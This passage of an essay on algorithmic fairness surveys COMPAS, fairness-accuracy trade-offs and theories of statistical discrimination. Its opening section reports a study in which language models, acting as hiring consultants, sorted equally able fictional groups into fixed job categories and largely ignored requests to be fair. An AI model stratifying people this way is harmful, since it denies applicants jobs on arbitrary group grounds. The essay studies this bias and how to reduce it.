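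*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) studied this with a hiring game. Participants tended to repeat choices that had worked, so one might keep hiring members of the Tufa group as doctors and members of the Weki group as janitors. Afterwards, participants described some groups as more competent or more caring than others. They belonged to none of the groups and had no past records to copy, which rules out two of the usual explanations for prejudice.

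### Language models play the hiring game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Princeton and the University of Chicago, then gave the game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They told each model that it was a hiring consultant in Toma City and should make as many good hires as possible. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose a Tufa, an Aima, a Reku or a Weki for one vacancy, then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job. The researchers did not retrain the models during the game, so the models could learn only from the earlier choices and results in the conversation.

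The 20 jobs fell into four categories, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers rank high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth. To measure how far a decision-maker confined each group to particular categories, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index. If *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to one category, the spread of that group's hires is:

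spread = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over the four categories)

The spread is 2 if a group's hires are divided equally between the categories and 0 if they are all in one. The index for a run is:

stratification index = 2 − average spread of the four groups

The researchers averaged the index over 30 runs for each model and style of prompt. An index of 0 means every group got an equal mix of jobs, and 2 means each group worked in only one job category. Random hiring scores 0.25 instead of 0, because a group that gets about ten jobs in a game will rarely get an even mix by chance.

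To give a sense of scale, the last column of the table shows the share of each group's hires that would have to be in one category to produce the index if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

| Who filled the jobs | Stratification index | Equivalent share in one category |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 | 78% |
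| Average of the leading models | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when answering single questions, tended to do worse in the game. A company that tested only answers to single questions could therefore miss this problem. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued in today's much more capable models.

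Wu and colleagues think stronger models stratify more because they draw more precise inferences from earlier results. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, one of the researchers told MIT Technology Review that generalising from limited data is "literally a lot of what they're optimized for". For example, after learning that someone had failed as a doctor, a model might stop hiring members of that person's group as doctors and hire them as janitors instead. Generalising like this is often useful, but here the failure was random.

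The pattern also appeared in two tasks without points or fictional jobs. The average index was 1.13 when models assigned refugees to Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps. Models also stratified when they used a common framework for AI agents and made each assignment by calling a software tool.

Another experiment gave the groups different strengths. Each had a 90% chance of success in one category of job, and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to explore, but the evidence for that is weak. Even a model that explored evenly could have tried each group only two or three times in each category, or five times in the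 longer game, which is far too few to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one.

### Asking for fairness and paying for variety

Choosing fairly would not have reduced the number of successes in the original game, since any way of filling the 40 jobs produces 36 successes on average. Even so, the models had to be given a reason to vary their choices. Asking them to reason before answering reduced stratification slightly, but the reduction was often too small to rule out chance. Increasing the randomness of their answers had no significant effect on three of the four models tested this way, and the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, still had an index of 0.91.

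Making success rarer helped more, because repeated failure gives a model reason to try something else. When every applicant had only a 10% chance of success, Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, which had done best in this version, with more realistic chances of success, from 6% to 87% depending on the job. Its index rose to 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

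Information about individuals also helped. In the refugee experiment, giving the models each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42, so even irrelevant details made the models rely somewhat less on ethnicity. Gemini and Claude still had indices of around 0.7 with the extra information.

The researchers then changed the written instructions. They asked the models to be fair, told them that they valued equality, or described Toma City as a place that valued diversity. These appeals sometimes reduced stratification, but much less than a fourth instruction that offered a bonus for variety. The bonus for each hire was:

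bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + number of people from that group already hired in that category)

The first Tufa hired in a category earned an extra point, the second earned half a point and the third earned a third of a point. Almost all the models then spread jobs more evenly than random choice would have, and more evenly than people offered the same bonus, though Gemini remained biased. Kearns and Roth's advice to state the missing value precisely worked well here, probably because a model could calculate what each choice would earn, whereas a request to be fair left it to decide what fairness required.

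Wu and colleagues warn that the bonus can do harm when groups do differ. In a version where each group was suited to a different category, the bonus lowered the success rate by penalising correct choices. An employer seldom knows in advance whether the groups differ. With real groups, the bonus would also reward a system for choosing people by race or sex, which could itself be disparate treatment. Rewarding a system for trying applicants it is uncertain about, whatever their group, would encourage exploration without rewarding choices by race or sex.

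### How new the biases are

Wu and colleagues argue that the models created these biases instead of repeating ones from their training. If so, the favoured group should change from run to run. To test this, they scored how much the mix of jobs given to the same group differed between runs, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (no overlap). The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so different groups usually did well in different runs.

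Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, scoring 0.61 when it reasoned first but only 0.30 when it answered directly. A model that confined each group to one category, and picked those categories at random in each run, would score about 0.75, because two random picks from four categories match a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 confined the groups almost completely when it answered directly, so its score of 0.30 means that each group usually ended up in the same jobs from run to run. OpenAI's o3, which stratified even more, scored 0.48, so its choices may not have been entirely new in each run either.

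To check for existing associations, the researchers asked models to fill single vacancies, with no earlier results to learn from. Claude Sonnet 4's 400 direct answers had a stratification index of 0.234, whereas 400 evenly random choices would give an index of only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore seems to have had preferences before it received any feedback, perhaps because of how the names sound or because the prompt always listed them in the same order. Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.190, probably had some too. The researchers considered Claude Sonnet 4's result reassuring because it was below the 0.25 for random hiring, but that figure comes from games with 40 choices, and chance produces much more unevenness in a smaller sample.

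A small initial preference can have a large effect, because it determines which group gets the first chance to succeed. In simulations by Bai and colleagues, a program that started with a higher estimate of one group settled on that group faster. Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers may therefore reflect a slight existing preference that a feedback loop strengthened. For the other models, the changes from run to run are good evidence that most of the bias arose during the game.

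Existing prejudice mattered more when the groups were real. Wu and colleagues repeated the game with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and with jobs stereotypically linked to each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again produced high indices, from 1.21 to 1.52, but their scores for variation between runs were only 0.14 to 0.30. The same groups tended to get the same kinds of jobs from run to run, as would happen if the models had absorbed the stereotypes in training.

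Other research suggests that bias can arise where none existed before. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let groups of language models interact until they settled on shared conventions. Strong collective preferences emerged even when the individual models had shown none, though these preferences were between conventions, not groups of people.

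### From Toma City to real employers

The game shows that a system can separate equal groups without prejudiced records or instructions to treat them differently, but not how often this happens in recruitment. The models had only a group name for each applicant, so group was the only difference they could use. The instructions also included a statement that jobs may require different kinds of skills, which could have encouraged the models to look for differences between groups. Real applications contain much more information, and relevant information reduced stratification in the refugee experiment. But they also contain many proxies, and a system could learn the same kind of false generalization about graduates of a particular college.

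Employers also learn more slowly than the models did. They may wait months to find out whether a hire has succeeded, and many recruiting tools don't update after each decision. The problem remains, though, because a company that retrained its software once a year on its employees' performance would still learn nothing about the applicants it had rejected.

Such biases do more harm across a labour market when they are the same at every employer. If a thousand employers each ran a separate system, and each system came to favour a group by chance, every group would lose jobs at some firms and gain them at others. If the systems started with the same slight preference, or shared one record of results, the same group would lose jobs at nearly every firm. The consistency of Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers is therefore more worrying than its index alone.

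An employer could test for the problem by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants its system rejects and hiring the good ones. Their later performance would show whether the system had underestimated them. This would require extra interviews and might lead to a few worse hires, so an employer that looks only at this year's results has little reason to do it.

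## Whether fairness really costs accuracy

The view that discrimination comes from optimal decisions assumes that the best decision conflicts with fairness. People often confuse two claims about such conflicts. One is that measures of fairness conflict with each other, so a system that satisfies one must violate another. The other is that fairness conflicts with accuracy, so a fairer system makes more mistakes. The conflict between measures follows from arithmetic and applies to human judges as much as to software. The conflict with accuracy varies from system to system, and researchers who measured it have found anything from a serious loss of accuracy to none.

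### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk score.

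Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for everyone, since about the same share of high-risk defendants reoffended among Black and white people. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found much the same for individual scores. For example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

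ProPublica and Northpointe both had their facts right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the pattern ProPublica objected to follows from the one Northpointe defended whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. In the Broward County records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The argument uses four quantities, each measured within one group. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of people marked as high-risk who reoffend. The true positive rate, *TPR*, is the share of reoffenders whom the program marks as high-risk. The false positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program marks as high-risk.

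In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly marks *TPR* × *pN* of them. Since correct marks make up a share *PPV* of all high-risk marks, there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* false alarms for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives:

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × *TPR*

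If *PPV* and *TPR* are both 0.7 in two groups, the last two terms multiply to 0.3, so the false positive rate is 0.3 × *p*/(1 − *p*). That is 30% for a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 7.5% for a group with a base rate of 0.2. The table gives the counts for 1,000 people in each group.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders marked high-risk | 350 | 140 |
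| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False alarms | 150 | 60 |
| Everyone marked high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

If a court gave everyone marked high-risk twelve months in jail and released everyone else, people who would never have reoffended would serve 3.6 months on average in the first group and 0.9 months in the second. With the Broward County base rates, equal *PPV* and *TPR* would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS also marked a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended as high-risk. Differences in criminal records explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and type of charge, and found that among defendants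 who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. In the example, the program could keep its *PPV* at 70% and cut the first group's false positive rate to 7.5%, but it would then mark only 17.5% of that group's reoffenders as high-risk, instead of 70%. It could instead have a *TPR* of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. A high-risk mark would then mean a 70% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 37% chance in the second, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same mark differently depending on the group. Chouldechova thinks that letting the mark's meaning differ may still be better in some cases.

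### The theorem and its exceptions

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions. Calibration requires, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. Balance for the positive class requires reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same of people who do not reoffend.

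The core of the proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. If its reoffenders have an average score of *x* and everyone else has an average of *y*, then:

*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

This rearranges to *p* × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *y*. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the program must predict every case correctly.

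There are therefore two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three, but it is useless for telling people apart. Coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. In Chouldechova's version, which concerns a yes-or-no mark, a program that never raised a false alarm would also avoid the conflict, even if it missed many reoffenders.

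These results support the view that some disparities do not come from carelessness. COMPAS's developers could not have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe by being more careful, as long as the recorded base rates differed and their predictions were imperfect. But the results don't show whether fairness reduces accuracy, because they apply equally to a good program, a bad one, and a judge who guesses.

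### What fairness cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the same county's records to measure the tradeoff between fairness and preventing violent crime. They built their own model of the risk that a defendant would commit a violent crime within two years, leaving out race. They imagined a court that detained 30% of defendants before trial. The court would prevent as much violent crime as possible by detaining everyone above a single risk threshold, because any other way of detaining the same number of people would replace a riskier person with a less risky one.

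The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. For each of three fairness requirements, the researchers then found the rule that prevented the most crime while meeting that requirement.

| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would have released |
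|---|---:|---:|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the way to equalise detention rates or false positive rates with the least loss of public safety is to give each group its own threshold. Suppose the court detains Black defendants whose risk is above 20% and white defendants whose risk is above 10%. At the margin, it releases somebody with a 20% chance of committing a violent crime and detains somebody with a 10% chance, so every ten swaps add about one crime. It also jails some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who are just as risky. The researchers point out that a single threshold satisfies one important understanding of equality, because it holds everybody to the same standard.

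The conflict can arise even when groups have the same base rate. Suppose two groups both have an average risk of 20%. In the first, everyone has a risk of 20%, while in the second, half have a risk of 5% and half have 35%. If people with a risk above 30% are detained, nobody from the first group is detained and half of the second group is.

This is good evidence that fairness can involve a real tradeoff, but the finding applies to one county, one model and one use of that model. The researchers suggest that a court could ease the tradeoff by collecting better information, detaining fewer people, or requiring risky defendants to accept supervision in the community, so that a mistake does less harm.

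### Programmes in which fairness cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four cases in which resources were too limited to help everyone who needed it. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose in California had too few inspectors to check its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The researchers used public data to devise the fourth case, which involved helping 1,000 teachers' appeals for classroom funding that were likely to fail.

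In each case a model ranked the candidates, and the programme served those at the top of the list. The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of people served who needed help (*PPV*). They measured fairness by whether the programme served the same share of those in need in each group (*TPR*). Before any correction, this share was 50% higher for white people than for others in Kansas, and the gap among Salvadoran students was as large as 250%.

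The correction took more people from the group that the model had neglected and fewer from the other, while keeping the list the same length. The researchers used past records to choose how many people to take from each group, then tested those numbers on later records. The disparities shrank greatly, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases. More complicated methods did no better. One that picked the best model for each group separately worked less well for Hispanic people in Kansas, probably because there were too few of them to show reliably which model was best.

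How much accuracy a correction loses depends on how many people it swaps and how much their chances of needing help differ. Suppose a programme has 500 places and must move 40 of them to another group. If the people who lose their places had a 52% chance of needing help and their replacements have a 48% chance, the programme reaches on average 1.6 fewer people in need, and precision falls by about a third of a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this difference stays small when places are scarce, because people just above and just below a high cutoff are both likely to need help. They expect larger losses where a programme has more places, or where the available data predict one group's needs much less well than the other's.

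The results from Florida and these programmes are closer than they sound, because they use different scales. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and the other 700 commit 100 violent crimes. A 9% rise means nine more crimes, or roughly nine fewer dangerous people among the 300 in detention, so precision falls by about three percentage points. That is still more than any of the four programmes lost, and a violent crime is much worse than a wasted offer of help. The two studies also used different definitions of fairness. A court could lose little accuracy by catching the same share of dangerous people in each group, but lose a lot by detaining each group at the same rate.

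### When accuracy and fairness improve together

Sometimes a more accurate model is also fairer. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies property taxes, which US counties charge in proportion to the estimated value of a home. Assessors tend to value cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low, so owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. If a county values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the first owner pays tax on 150% of the home's value and the second on 90%. As in Phelps's rule, the estimates are pulled towards the average, because an assessor who knows little about a house relies on what local houses are usually worth. Better information about each house corrects both errors.

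Using records of 26 million sales, the researchers compared simple valuation models with models that used more details about each property. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The researchers then added census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of those, and in the other nine, one improved and the other worsened.

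Correcting errors in home valuations doesn't always make a property tax fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal makes a valuation more accurate, but the tax becomes less fair when most successful appeals come from rich owners.

The result for property tax also depends on what counts as fair. Smith and colleagues call a set of valuations fair if its errors do not favour expensive homes, so a perfectly accurate model would be fair. If fairness in lending means approving two groups at equal rates, even a perfectly accurate model will be unfair when the groups repay at different rates.

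Researchers call the limit of such improvements a frontier. A model on the frontier cannot be made fairer without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less fair. Many counties are well below the frontier and can improve both fairness and accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated what a court gives up by moving along the frontier once it is already using its risk estimates as well as it can, so their result and the property tax result can both be right.

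### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

A developer can sometimes make a system fairer by choosing a different model with the same accuracy. Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Both models are right 85% of the time, and 75 of each model's 150 mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. The first model wrongly refuses 45 people from A and 30 from B, and the second wrongly refuses 65 from A and 10 from B. If their other mistakes are the same, the second model's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for group B and 2.5 points lower for group A.

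Such models exist because training usually involves chance. The software may randomly select which records to train on, their order, or which inputs to use. Limited data cannot determine how to treat every borderline applicant, so models trained slightly differently make different mistakes. Training rewards making few mistakes overall, and many different sets of mistakes have nearly the same total.

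In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of models with each of three common methods on public data about income, employment and mortgages. They recorded each model's accuracy and its disparate impact, the difference between the rates at which it selected white people and everyone else. Disparate impact often varied by about 20% across the models, but accuracy varied by less than 5% in almost every case. The main exception was one method, random forests, on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the least disparate impact could have lowered accuracy by about 5%.

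A lender shouldn't expect to gain the full 20%, since its first model is unlikely to be the worst of thousands. The researchers also used samples of only 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions, which would probably make their models more alike. Still, training about four million models for the search would have cost only roughly $165 on rented computers, and after about 60 models, each extra one added very little benefit.

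Hays and colleagues also worked out when a developer can reasonably stop searching for a less discriminatory model, which matters because US law may penalise firms that refuse such an alternative. Their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller gap between groups than the best one so far, then multiplies that limit by the largest possible improvement. After 100 models, the chance is at most about 7.4%, with 95% confidence. If the best model has a gap of 10 percentage points, training another will therefore narrow it by at most 0.74 points on average. The guarantee covers only retraining by the same procedure, so better inputs or a different label might reduce the gap further.

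If a developer can remove a disparity by retraining the model at the same accuracy, the disparity comes from the developer's design choices, whether or not the developer knew a fairer model was possible. Optimal decisions still conflict with fairness in cases where every accurate model produces a similar gap.

### Accuracy measured against biased labels

Researchers usually measure accuracy by how often a model agrees with the recorded label. If the label is biased, a fairer model can look less accurate when it is actually more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group would repay a loan, but prejudiced loan officers recorded only 40 of them as good risks. A model that copies the officers agrees with the records every time but is wrong about 20 people. A model that approves exactly the 60 who would repay agrees with the records only 80% of the time. Anyone who trusts the records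 will conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had a similarly misleading label.

To test this, researchers need a second, better label for the same people. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used records of 856 school pupils that included both their actual results and other people's predictions of those results. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed were more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions, but fairness and accuracy improved together when measured against the actual results. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports a milder result from simulated data. A fairer model did worse than an unfair one on the recorded outcome, but about equally well on the outcome the decision-maker wanted.

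Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that there is always an ideal dataset on which the fairest model is also the most accurate. But they didn't prove that this dataset describes the real world. Two groups might repay loans equally often in a fair society, but if they currently don't, a bank that lends as if they did will lose money.

Biased labels can also hide unfairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested software that outlines parts of photographs, such as faces, and deliberately corrupted some of the outlines the software learned from. When the researchers raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups grew from 5.5% to 17.0%, measured against the correct outlines. A developer who measured the gap against the corrupted outlines would have seen it shrink from 11.4%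 to 10.0%.

The same problem affects the COMPAS dispute, because the records show arrests, not crimes. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose 60% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch five in six reoffenders from one group and one in three from the other. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 20%, as in the earlier example, entirely because of policing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that this matters less for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for it is in line with victims' reports and with what people say about their own offending. Their reply makes it less likely that biased arrests account for the trade-off they found, but it wouldn't hold for a study of drug offences.

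Researchers often leave this question open. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers commonly admit their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) goes further and calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false whenever researchers measure accuracy on data they assume is biased. That claim is too strong as a general rule, because biased labels can exaggerate a trade-off without creating all of it.

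### Finding out whether a particular system faces a trade-off

To find out whether fairness would make a particular system less accurate, its developers first have to check the label. A bank could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. A hospital could have doctors examine some patients instead of relying on the patients' bills. If the groups differ less on the better measure than on the label, at least part of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy came from the records.

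The next step is to look for a better model. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) describes a statistical test for this. An analyst uses part of the data to find a candidate that seems both fairer and more accurate than the current algorithm, then uses the rest to check that the improvement was not luck. A candidate that passes shows that the current disparity is unnecessary. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the disparity is necessary, because the analyst may have searched among the wrong kinds of model or had too little data.

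Small groups cause the same problem here as under the four-fifths rule. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends replacing such fixed limits with statistical tests that account for group size.

If developers can't find a better model, they can estimate how close the current one is to the frontier. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) do this in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, using only each person's group and probability of the outcome in question, such as repaying a loan. The most accurate rule is to approve everyone whose probability is at least 50%. Narrowing a gap in approval rates with the least loss of accuracy means raising the cutoff for one group and lowering it for the other. The cutoff moves further for the smaller group, because each changed decision has a larger effect on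 that group's rate. For example, if the groups make up 80% and 20% of applicants, a shift of 5 percentage points for the larger group is paired with a shift of 20 points for the smaller one.

The researchers can then calculate the lowest possible error rate for each size of gap. If a lender's model has an 18% error rate and the lowest possible rate at the same gap is 14%, the lender has room to narrow the gap without making more errors. If its model is already at 14%, narrowing the gap will reduce accuracy unless the lender finds more informative inputs. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the underlying probabilities, so a biased label would distort its results too.

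Even when the trade-off has been measured, someone must still decide how much accuracy to give up. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on hiring, mortgages, prison sentences and medical insurance. One question asked them to choose among hiring programs, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was often wrong. People's preferences on such trade-offs depended heavily on the setting. They also tended to see unfair results as inaccurate, so many may not have recognised that they were choosing between fairness and accuracy.

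## Whether it is wrong to act on an accurate generalisation about a group

Some conflicts between accuracy and fairness remain after developers have corrected the labels and looked for better models. Phelps's employer, for example, makes better hires by using true group averages. If acting on a true average can be wrong in itself, such a decision may be discriminatory even when it does little harm. Otherwise, it is unfair only when its results are bad enough.

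Car insurance is a good test case because it is true that young men tend to make more expensive claims than women. Insurers have generally charged them more for that reason, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Suppose an insurer covers 100 men and 100 women aged 20. Each year 10 of the men and 5 of the women have a crash, and each crash costs £10,000. Ignoring overheads, the insurer can cover its costs by charging men £1,000 and women £500, or by charging everyone £750. With separate prices, the 90 men who don't crash pay twice as much as the 95 women who don't.

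### Judging the surcharge by its effects

The efficiency defence is that people should pay the costs they can be expected to create. At a single price of £750, a young man who values driving at £900 a year will buy insurance, although he adds £1,000 to expected claims. A young woman who values driving at £600 will not, although she would add only £500. Charging young men £1,000 and young women £500 avoids both mistakes, because he would then not buy insurance and she would.

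Chief Justice Warren Burger used a similar argument in a 1978 U.S. Supreme Court case about pensions. He wrote that nobody can know in advance when a particular employee will die, so it is "only rational" to let pension funds rely on proven differences between men and women. In *Injustice by Generalization*, the German law professor Erich Schanze adds that detailed pricing divides the cost of accidents more fairly among the people who share it.

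The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nobody can avoid generalising. Most people accept a fixed retirement age for airline pilots, even though it forces out some pilots who could fly safely for another ten years. Schauer doesn't defend every accurate generalisation, partly because people tend to give race more weight than the figures justify.

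Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, also judges discrimination by its consequences but weighs them differently. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) he argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. On his view, a loss matters more if the person was already badly off, and what people deserve matters too. An efficient practice can therefore be wrong if it harms the people who are worst off.

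By this standard the surcharge on young men is probably acceptable. Each young man pays £250 more than he would under a single price and each young woman pays £250 less, but young men are not generally much worse off than young women. The answer might differ for a young man on a low wage who needs a car to get to work. It would very likely differ for an equally accurate surcharge on residents of a poor Black neighbourhood, who have less money and often face discrimination elsewhere.

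Cases where nobody loses anything are difficult for the harm-based account. Suppose a landlord turns away a Black tenant out of contempt, and the tenant finds a better and cheaper flat the same afternoon. Many people would say the landlord has wronged the tenant. Someone who judges only by harm can say that the landlord has a bad character and that such refusals usually do damage, but not that this refusal did.

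### Respect for the person

A careful young man's objection that the insurer isn't treating him as an individual would, taken literally, rule out nearly every prediction. Even a clean driving record matters only because drivers with clean records crash less often on average. Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include facts about their group.

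Benjamin Eidelson states the objection more precisely in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He thinks that respecting people as individuals involves respecting their autonomy, which sets two conditions. A decision-maker must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how somebody has used their freedom to shape their life and, when predicting that person's choices, must not belittle their ability to choose for themselves. A decision-maker can use statistics and still meet both conditions.

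On this account, an insurer disrespects a man if it ignores his five years of careful driving and charges him by his sex alone. It can charge a new male driver the group rate without disrespecting him, because he has no driving record yet. Treating him as bound to drive recklessly because he is male would fail the second condition, but a price based on a 10% risk doesn't imply that.

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that the wrong lies in what an act expresses. She thinks it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people. A distinction demeans people if it treats them as having less moral worth than others and the person drawing it has enough power or status to put them down. In one of her examples, a school principal seats pupils on two sides of a hall. Dividing them by race is demeaning because of the history of segregation, while dividing them by surname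 is not. This is true whatever the principal intends and however accurate any statistic may be.

Charging young men higher premiums probably demeans nobody in Hellman's sense. Few people take a high premium to mean that men are inferior, and men have not historically been excluded for being men. A surcharge on Black drivers probably would demean them, even if it were based on equally good figures. Her view explains why the two cases feel so different, but it depends on social meanings that people may interpret in different ways.

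Software makes this question harder because often nobody sees the rule it follows. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (Sahlgren, 2020) applies a modified version of Eidelson's theory to such systems and traces the wrong to harm, demeaning social meaning and the reinforcement of stigma. Sahlgren accepts the awkward implication that, in a limited set of cases, secret discrimination by a system may not be morally wrong, since nobody receives the demeaning message. But he argues that secrecy is objectionable for other reasons, such as the loss of accountability.

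### Needing more evidence when a mistake would wrong someone

Rima Basu, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger and Sarah Moss defend versions of moral encroachment, the idea that how much evidence a person needs to be entitled to a belief depends partly on how morally bad it would be to be mistaken. A 90% chance may be enough to justify believing that a parcel will arrive tomorrow, but not that a particular colleague is a thief.

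Basu holds that a belief can wrong somebody even if the believer never acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), she discusses someone who concludes from tipping statistics that a Black diner will tip badly. She thinks this belief can wrong the diner even if the statistics are accurate and the diner does tip badly, so the believer needs better evidence than a group average.

Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means relying on it and ignoring the chance that it is false. Her example is assuming that a Salvadorean man at a school is a janitor because most Salvadoreans there are. One such mistake may do little harm, but the same people face it repeatedly because many strangers draw the same inference. The combined harm means that each stranger needs stronger evidence before accepting the claim.

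These arguments are weak against the insurer, because it doesn't have to believe that any particular young man will crash, and it takes full account of the chance that he won't. They apply better to a bank whose software labels a customer a fraudster and freezes the account.

Moss extends the idea to probabilities. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) she argues that people can know or fail to know that something is 10% likely, and that in many situations they have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. An insurer that hasn't considered whether a particular man is an exception may therefore not know that his risk is 10%, even though 10% of young men crash. This objection applies to the surcharge, but it may also apply to most other insurance prices. Moss could reply that a few hundred pounds is too small a stake to create the duty, in which case the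 surcharge is permissible.

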